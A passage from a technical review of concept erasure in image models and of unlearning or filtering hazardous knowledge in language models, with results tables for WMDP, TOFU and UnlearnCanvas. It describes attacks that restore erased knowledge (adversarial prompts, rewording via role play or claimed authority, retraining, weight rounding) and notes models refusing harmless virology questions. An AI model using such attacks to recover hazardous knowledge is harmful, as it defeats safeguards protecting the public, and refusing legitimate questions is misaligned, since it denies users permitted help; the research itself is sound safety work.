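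Real erasures differ from this calculation in several ways. The key and value matrices are linear, but the attention weights and most later steps are not, so a shift of 80% might leave the donkey looking normal or turn it into something else. In the calculation, erasing "donkey" would also shift "horse" by 80%, but the damage measured in practice often differs between the two directions. A word's vector also changes with the rest of the prompt, and in Flux it changes from layer to layer. Fine-tuning methods alter many layers at once and don't look for the smallest update.

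Two concepts can still be separable when their vectors have a cosine of 0.8. A rule that acted only on vectors with a cosine above 0.9 with "horse" would redirect "horse" and leave "donkey" unchanged, although it would also miss "steed". Such a rule is nonlinear because it has to recognise the target before changing anything, which is roughly how the next group of methods works.

### Sorting the activity into features

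Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erase concepts with a sparse autoencoder, the feature-splitting tool that Shi and colleagues used to bring concepts back. They insert it after one block of Stable Diffusion and score each feature i for a concept c:

score = (feature i's share of all activity in pictures with c) − (its share in pictures without c)

While the model generates a picture, the program multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active, and leaves the other features unchanged. Removing an object took about two features on average.

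SAeUron and its successors were tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that covers 20 kinds of object in 50 styles and includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw every combination. SAeUron did very well on styles, erasing the chosen one in 96.8% of pictures while classifiers still recognised 98.7% of other styles and 98.1% of objects. Objects were harder to erase, and two later methods tried to do better.

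SAEmnesia uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature. Cassano and colleagues further train an ordinary sparse autoencoder, rewarding the assigned feature when its concept is present. For "flowers", the best feature's score rose from 0.017 to 0.040, while the scores of most others stayed low. A developer then only has to tune the strength of the edit for each concept, which takes 7 trials instead of 210.

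SAEParate, from Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, lets a concept use several features but trains the overall patterns to differ. If u_i is the pattern for picture i, scaled to length 1, the added loss for a pair of pictures i and j of the same concept is

−log [ exp(u_i·u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ]

The sum covers all the other pictures in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss penalises similarity. The loss is low when i resembles j more than it resembles pictures of other concepts. The encoder also gets an extra nonlinear layer.

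The table shows the results for erasing objects, including three separate measurements of SAeUron.

| Method | Tested by | Target object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAeUron | Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron | Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | Cassano and colleagues | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
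| SAEParate | Kim and colleagues | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The three sets of figures for SAeUron differ by as much as 21 points, so any ranking probably depends partly on who tuned the method. SalUn, which changes the model's weights instead of using sparse features, does almost as well as SAEParate, averaging 94.3% across the same three measures compared with 95.1%.

SAEParate has a clearer advantage when the target is a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style. The model should still draw dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. SAeUron erased 63% of such combinations but kept the style in only 17% of the pictures that should have had it, so flowers also stopped looking like cartoons. SAEParate erased 94%, and it kept the style in 93% and the object in 92% of the pictures that should have had them. In the tests on single objects, the features it selected for different concepts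 no longer overlapped.

This result may be weaker evidence for separate concepts than it appears, because the separation could come largely from the added tool. On a smaller set of objects, an ordinary sparse autoencoder erased 58% of targets. Adding only the new loss raised this to 84%, adding only the nonlinear layer lowered it to 48%, and adding both raised it to 96%. The average patterns for different concepts also stayed similar until Kim and colleagues used both changes. If the model's own activity already represented concepts in separate directions, a linear encoder should have found them more easily. SAEParate may have learned to recognise each labelled concept well enough to allow a precise intervention, whether or not the denoiser stores those concepts separately.

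SAEmnesia shows the limits of forcing each concept into one feature. In SAeUron, cats and dogs had the same most active feature at 10 steps of the generation process. The main version of SAEmnesia also had 10 such steps, though some variants had none. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other. After they erased nine objects together, average accuracy on everything else was 61%, which was better than SAeUron's 48% but still far from selective. Nudity needed more than one feature. When they used one, a detector still found 47 exposed body parts in the test pictures, compared with 9 when they used two and 743 for the unmodified model. SAeUron needed 205 features to get down to 18.

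The evidence on adversarial prompts conflicts. Cywiński and Deja reported that UnlearnDiffAtk barely reduced SAeUron's success. Cassano and colleagues ran the attack on objects with the same basic settings (a five-token prefix and 40 rounds of optimisation), and the share of images without the target object fell from 84% to 34% for SAeUron and from 98% to 58% for SAEmnesia.

All three methods are useful for studying how a model represents concepts, but they suppress concepts rather than remove them because, like CARE, they leave the weights unchanged.

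### Separate routes from words to the picture

Two words in a prompt can also influence different areas of the picture. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, used this to ask how far Stable Diffusion XL separates content from style. They generated pictures from 16,000 prompts, combining 80 everyday subjects with 50 artists or movements in four different wordings. For each picture, they used the attention maps to mark the areas that the content word and the style word influenced most. Their measure is

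Δ = average overlap of other word pairs − overlap of content and style

Overlap is the area that both words influence, divided by the area that at least one of them influences. A positive Δ means that content and style words overlap less than words in the same prompt usually do.

On average they were, but the gap varied a lot between artists. It was 0.35 for Dürer, 0.27 for Monet and 0.12 for Van Gogh. Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average, −0.07. When prompted for a cow in his style, the model produced a cow wearing clothes. When prompted for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, it added a woman. Among the subjects, giraffes were the easiest to separate from style and people the hardest.

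The study measures areas of the picture, not weights or directions in the network, so a style word that mainly affects the background will score as well separated from the giraffe, even if the same layers handle both words and the style reaches the giraffe through self-attention. The odd pictures are more informative about erasure. If the model treats clothing or women as part of an artist's style, erasing the artist could affect those too, and a test of brushwork alone would miss that effect.

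A developer can also try to block a word before it reaches the denoiser. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, do this with a method called HiRM, which edits only the CLIP text encoder. Earlier causal tracing had found that, in the first versions of Stable Diffusion, visual concepts depend on the encoder's first layer. HiRM therefore changes only the first block of the encoder, but it judges the result at the last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt has come together:

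minimise (1/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − s·r_t‖²

h_t is the last block's output for token t of a prompt that names the target, T is the number of tokens, and s sets the strength. The replacement r_t is either a random direction or the output for a broader term, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

Separating the place of the edit from the place of the goal mattered. Pushing the first block's own output in random directions reduced nudity in response to a set of risky prompts from 24.8% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the CLIP score for ordinary captions from 31.0 to 18.7. The first block evidently handles features that many concepts need. When the goal was at the last block and the replacement was a broader term, HiRM erased 96% of target objects on UnlearnCanvas and kept 98% of the others. For styles, the figures were 96% and 93%.

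Because Flux also uses CLIP, the researchers could put the edited encoder into Flux without further training. They tested this only for nudity, using the version of HiRM with random directions. The share of nude pictures fell from 88% to 38% on adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, but only from 4.5% to 3.2% on ordinary risky prompts. The CLIP score for ordinary captions did not change. Flux also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM does not edit, so information about nudity can still reach the denoiser. Adding HiRM to EraseAnything, which edits Flux's denoiser, cut the share on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 29% to 3%.

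A HiRM edit made for one model partly works in another, which shows that the processing of a word can be separated from the denoiser, the network that generates the image. But HiRM, like AdvUnlearn, removes nothing from the denoiser itself.

The routes for different concepts are not fully separate either. Lee and colleagues combined a denoiser from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities with a text encoder from which HiRM had erased nudity. Accuracy on the celebrities the model was supposed to keep fell from 88% to 79%.

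## Can dangerous knowledge be erased from a language model after training?

Developers can train a finished language model to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping most of its other abilities. But with most methods tested so far, much of the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training or persistent questioning brings it back. This kind of erasure is called unlearning in language models, and one method comes directly from image models.

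### Guidance for text

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted ESD, the method that trains negative guidance into an image model's weights. Their version, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the fact that a language model predicts each token from the text before it. A passage about viruses is more likely after an introduction that presents the writer as a virologist. ELM compares two introductions, c₋ for an expert in bioweapons and c₊ for a novice, and aims for this distribution over passages X:

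P_new(X) ∝ P_old(X) · [P_old(X | c₊) / P_old(X | c₋)]^η

By Bayes' rule, the bracket reflects the model's estimate of how much more the passage resembles a novice's writing than an expert's, and η sets the strength. This formula makes the unwanted concept less likely and an alternative more likely, while ESD's formula does only the first.

The same formula applies to each token. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 30% without any introduction, 60% after the expert's introduction and 10% after the novice's. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.3 · (0.1 / 0.6) = 0.05. The program then rescales the weights of all tokens to add up to one.

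ELM trains a LoRA on the model's early layers to match these probabilities on dangerous text. A second term keeps the predictions for other text close to the original ones, and a third helps smaller models stay fluent. Without the second term, one model's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about what guessing would give. With all three terms, it fell only to 56.6%.

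### WMDP and RMU

The usual test for this work is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

A public test can't contain instructions for a weapon, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, and the dangerous material itself. WMDP tests only the middle level, on the theory that a model lacking this knowledge probably can't help much with the most dangerous tasks. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a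 plan.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which their paper calls CUT and later papers call RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss in this form:

L = Σ_hazardous ‖h_new(t) − s·u‖² + α · Σ_other ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's internal activity at token t, u is a random direction of length 1, s sets how far the activity moves, and α weights the second term. On hazardous text, the training pushes the activity towards the same meaningless vector for every token, so later layers receive little usable information. On other text, it keeps the activity as it was. HiRM, which edits the text encoder of an image model, uses the same kind of first term. The loss only disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, so the facts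 may remain in the weights.

Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU with ELM on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
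| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

On Zephyr, RMU and ELM did about equally well on the exams, but RMU's answers to hazardous questions were much less fluent. On Llama 3, ELM did clearly better. RMU's performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into one score and found that RMU raised it from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral 7B, but by no more than 0.01 on three other models of similar size. Their own variant of RMU did best on three of the four models but scored zero on Llama 3.1, which suggests that the model's general ability collapsed.

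### What else the model forgets

A model's MMLU score can drop only slightly while its accuracy falls more in subjects close to the target. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter model 166 ordinary virology questions without answer options. It answered 34.3% correctly before RMU and 24.7% afterwards. Gandikota and colleagues found that both RMU and ELM slightly lowered accuracy on harmless subjects near the erased ones. When they asked their ELM model how a difference between two families of viruses affects vaccine development, it replied that "alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue.

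Computer security has a similar problem, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest that companies could give the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. That would limit the harm from collateral damage, but it only works if companies control who can use the full model.

The choice of text for the second term also matters. *WMDP* includes harmless texts that closely resemble the hazardous ones. Training on these should protect neighbouring knowledge, whereas general text may mainly protect scores on general exams, as *TULIP* (2026) points out. Standard exams may also miss the damage altogether. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) looked for questions that the original model could answer and the unlearned one could not. In the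 worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of their test questions. This shows that large gaps can exist, but not how often ordinary users would run into them.

### Does the information leave the weights?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, then removal requires

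I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Calculating mutual information for a whole network is impractical, so Deeb and Roger used retraining instead. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, retraining shouldn't teach the model the answers to the test questions. It can only undo a general tendency to withhold or scramble such answers.

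They tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on false answers, and gradient ascent on the unwanted facts combined with ordinary training on other text. The facts were dates of historical events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

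The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and each of these sets of facts, when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing contributes to both accuracies, but most of the knowledge had survived. For example, if the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original margin over guessing.

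Retraining recovered much of the unlearned knowledge of historical dates even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the unlearning method, RMU, until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%.

The researchers also ran a control that most image studies lack. They invented names and birthdays and tried the same retraining on a model that had never learned them. That model scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining teaches very little by itself. The control doesn't cover the real-world facts, which are harder to keep independent.

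Unlearning worked best on the birthdays when the researchers had first taught them to the model in a short round of fine-tuning. The recovery rate was then below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on false answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Facts that a model learned recently may be easier to remove than facts from its original training, so tests with invented facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

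This test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method concealed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about the work, adds that the test would be difficult to apply to a model that is hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tried one method designed to make fine-tuning harder and overcame it by searching more widely for training settings. Their test also works only for separate facts, so it can't show whether a skill such as programming has been removed.

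Unlearned knowledge can sometimes return without any further training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that rounding the weights to 4 bits brings back a substantial part of the unlearned knowledge. Rounding adds no information about the subject, so the knowledge that returns must have been in the weights already.

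### Asking again in other words

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether questioning alone is enough. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on all of TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and then applied six unlearning methods.

Their main measure for ordinary questions, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with one that learned only about the authors to be kept. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' answers, so a value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. The scores of two methods that only alter the prompt dropped to almost zero when they had to cover 20 authors. The researchers used each of the other four methods, which change the model's weights, to unlearn two authors (40 questions), and then attacked the resulting models.

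The attack used a second language model to reword each question, for example by claiming special authority or setting up a role play, and to try again if the attempt failed. An automatic judge scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. NPO, the first method in the table, penalises the unwanted answers. SimNPO is a simpler version, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives.

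| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success, all eight types | Attack success, multiple-choice type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

In Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), unlearning barely reduced the success of attacks, even for the method with almost perfect Forget Quality. The paper presents this as a gap between information that appears forgotten and information that is hard to recover.

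The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was lenient. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model made up the jobs of an author's parents, giving architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, and the judge still scored the reply at 0.739. Some correct answers are also easy to guess, such as Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which was counted as a success.

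Gupta and colleagues don't report attacking a model that never learned about the two authors, which would have shown how often guesses pass. Calculating Forget Quality requires such a model, so the test would have taken little extra work. Still, some replies can't be guesses. For example, the AltPO model reproduced a whole sentence about Al-Kuwaiti winning the Prix Goncourt. The study therefore shows that some of the facts survived, but not how many.

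Translating the questions into seven languages revealed far less, with leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies. This may reflect the measure more than the models. The measure counts words shared with a reference answer, and if that answer was in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would score close to zero.

In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), the user tells the model two true facts about a forgotten author before asking a question. A model unlearned with SimNPO matched the correct answers slightly better than the original model did. This is weaker evidence of what the model had kept, because the user supplies information about the author.

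### Separating hazardous from harmless expertise

Two methods from 2026 try to deal with the overlap between dangerous and legitimate knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, protects the legitimate side geometrically, much as CARE does for characters in image models. The method records a layer's activity on harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, finds the main directions V of that activity, and lets the edit ΔW act only on what remains:

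W_new = W_old + ΔW · (I − V·Vᵀ)

If the activity h lies entirely within the protected directions, then (I − V·Vᵀ)·h = 0 and the edited layer gives the same output as before. In the layers Ronchetti chose, only 8% of the dimensions were needed to cover 95% of the harmless activity, which seemed to leave plenty of dimensions for the erasure.

The edit made models refuse more often but removed little knowledge. Qwen3.5 4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests after the edit, down from 22.5%, and never refused the matching harmless ones, though Ronchetti didn't check whether its answers to those were still correct. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite 4.2 3B's score on those questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before the edit, and that didn't change. Ronchetti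 concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they already tended to give.

Ronchetti also reports that 100 steps of further training didn't bring the hazardous knowledge back. But unlearning had lowered the tested model's score by only about one percentage point, so there was hardly anything to recover.

Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach with Token Inoculation, which keeps the knowledge and controls when the model uses it. They first continue the model's training on biology texts, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. Then they train it to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never supplies the token to the public, and users who type it themselves still get refusals.

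The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B when it had to write its own answers. Replies that are neither correct nor refusals are wrong. Refusal training uses the same refusals as Token Inoculation but leaves out the hazardous answers.

| Method | Hazardous biology: correct | Hazardous biology: refused | Ordinary virology: correct | Ordinary virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0% |
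| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 24.7% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |

Token Inoculation kept the most virology, though it refused nearly a third of the harmless questions. Its refusals may be safer than the wrong answers that unlearned models give. Automatic judges found usable hazardous details in 13.8% of RMU's replies to the hazardous questions and 6.9% of Token Inoculation's. In the multiple-choice version, the model's score on hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%.

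Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs to know the hazardous answers to tell which questions it should refuse. They tested this by varying the share of correct answers, from 30% to 100%, in the training with the token. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. If they are right, removing the knowledge would make precise refusals harder. However, the method offers no protection once somebody has the weights, a case Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude.

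### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that unlearning can lead to lasting removal. The researchers first make a model unlearn a capability and then distill that model, which means training a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. The student starts with random weights and learns what the unlearned model does, but not the abilities that the unlearned model still has and no longer shows.

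The same paper reports an experiment on ordinary unlearning in which a model was trained to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted material. This should be an ideal form of unlearning, but a little further training quickly brought the capability back. Matching the behaviour of a model without the knowledge is evidently not enough when training starts from the old weights.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so a less demanding version adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains that copy to imitate the unlearned one. More noise destroys more of the hidden capability but also requires more training to repair everything else. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining. The method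 also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

### The same pattern as in images?

Most of these results have a counterpart in image models. Either kind of model can pass a test with ordinary prompts and still produce the target when someone rewords the request. Training a language model on some unlearned facts restores others, much as training an image model on a few erased celebrities restored the rest. Removing hazardous biology also weakens a model's knowledge of virology, as erasing English springers worsens its images of other dog breeds. Ronchetti's method has the same problem as protecting neighbours in image models, because an edit that spares everything close to the target also spares much of the target. One difference is that gradient ascent in image models achieved real resistance to recovery by damaging other abilities, whereas RMU on Llama 3 could ruin the material it was supposed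 to keep and still leave the unlearned facts recoverable.

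## Does it work better to keep a capability out during training?

Giving a model a capability it never learned is usually harder than restoring one it has unlearned. But anyone with the model's weights and the material left out of training can still train the capability in. Researchers have estimated the computing cost in two cases, and it was less than 100 dollars in each.

Developers can leave the relevant text out of the training data. They can also confine what the model learns from that text to weights they later delete, or repeatedly train the model against the subject during pretraining.

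### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. To filter out this text, they first used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics. Documents containing at least two of these terms then went to a smaller model, which selected the ones to discard. About 92% of documents skipped this second step, so filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

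A stricter version discards every document that contains two listed terms, which removes about 8% of the pretraining data. The list includes ordinary words such as "bioinformatics", so this also removes a lot of harmless text about biology.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge exam that unlearning studies use. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Guessing scores about 25% on this version. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

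| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then two-stage for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the options, they scored about the same as random guessing. Their general ability hardly changed. However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of hazardous biology, so the filter only had to prevent a modest ability.

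O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activity on hazardous text much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to bring back.

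Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the margin over guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

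Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The experiment also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on artificial test documents, but adding it as a second stage slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge the filter had kept out.

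O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. They point to other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour.

### Removing words instead of documents

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. If an article about indoor farming mentions food poisoning, for example, a filter could remove the medical words and keep the rest.

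Researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to label the whole training set. In one version, the model can still read the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces those tokens so the model can't read them.

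Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, hiding medical tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for dropping whole documents. Both figures grew with model size. Because prediction improves slowly as computing increases, even a moderate difference in skill leads to a huge difference between these figures. On two medical exams, the model scored at about chance after either kind of filtering.

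The main advantage of token filtering is that it does less damage to related abilities. When the researchers varied the strictness of both filters, token filtering always reduced biology ability less for the same loss of medical ability. It still lowered scores on biology questions slightly.

Token filtering was also harder to undo. After token removal, the largest model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after RMU to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. When whole documents were dropped instead, it needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

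When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text, but that makes the model worse at everything else.

Token Inoculation argues that a model has to know hazardous answers to refuse the right questions. Rathi and Radford's results partly contradict this. When they trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. But the filtered models were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another. Such a model can probably learn to refuse a whole subject, but probably can't learn to refuse only the dangerous parts of it.

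### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train a model on the unwanted material but store what it learns in a reserved set of weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed this into Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM.

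Suppose a developer wants a model without biology. The method works as follows:

1. **Reserve some weights.** In each layer, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and neurons for biology. Call their weights θ_B and all the others θ_R.
2. **Sort the text.** A classifier labels some text as biology and some as safe. The rest stays unlabelled.
3. **Train on biology.** The model reads the text with all its weights active, and the program calculates gradients g_B and g_R for the two sets. It then replaces g_R with zero, so a plain gradient step of size η gives θ_B ← θ_B − η·g_B and leaves θ_R unchanged.
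4. **Train on safe text.** The program temporarily sets θ_B to zero, so the model has to manage without the biology weights, and only θ_R changes.
5. **Train on unlabelled text.** Training proceeds normally and can change every weight.
6. **Delete.** After training, the developer sets θ_B to zero for good.

The method can improve on a filter at step 5. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text should mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a trained model and found that text on the unwanted subject produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than other text did.

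They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a model of 64 million parameters that was supposed to lose its Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and compared the result with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. By this definition, any Spanish that a filter misses has a leakage of 100%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The SGTM model was somewhat worse at English, however. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed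 80% of its training.

The second test was more realistic. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM to a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

SGTM removed more biology than either filter, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. It damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science more than the weak filter did, but less than the strict one. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%, whereas the filtered models became slightly better at general subjects because they spent all their training on the remaining text.

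Fine-tuning could undo all of these methods, though at different speeds. The table shows how much biology text it took, for each method, to match a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so relearning took roughly two thirds as much text as the weak filter had removed. The filtered and SGTM models seem to have learned biology almost from scratch, while the RMU model evidently still had some knowledge of it.

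*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters with a method called GRAM. It adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 versions of the model, so a company could give virologists one version and the public another.

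With accurate labels, GRAM kept subjects out about as well as separate filtered models did. With half the labels missing, it kept them out much better. It predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered models did as well as one 85% of the way through. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning as well as the filtered models did, but that test used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues warn that all such methods may fail when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

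### Suppressing it throughout pretraining

Filtering keeps a subject away from the model without training the model to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add that second part, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They remove the fifth of the training text that a classifier rates as most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, this step is

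θ ← θ + c·η·∇L_medical(θ)

where L_medical is the error in predicting medical text, η is the current size of an ordinary training step and c is a multiplier, usually 5. The plus sign makes the error larger.

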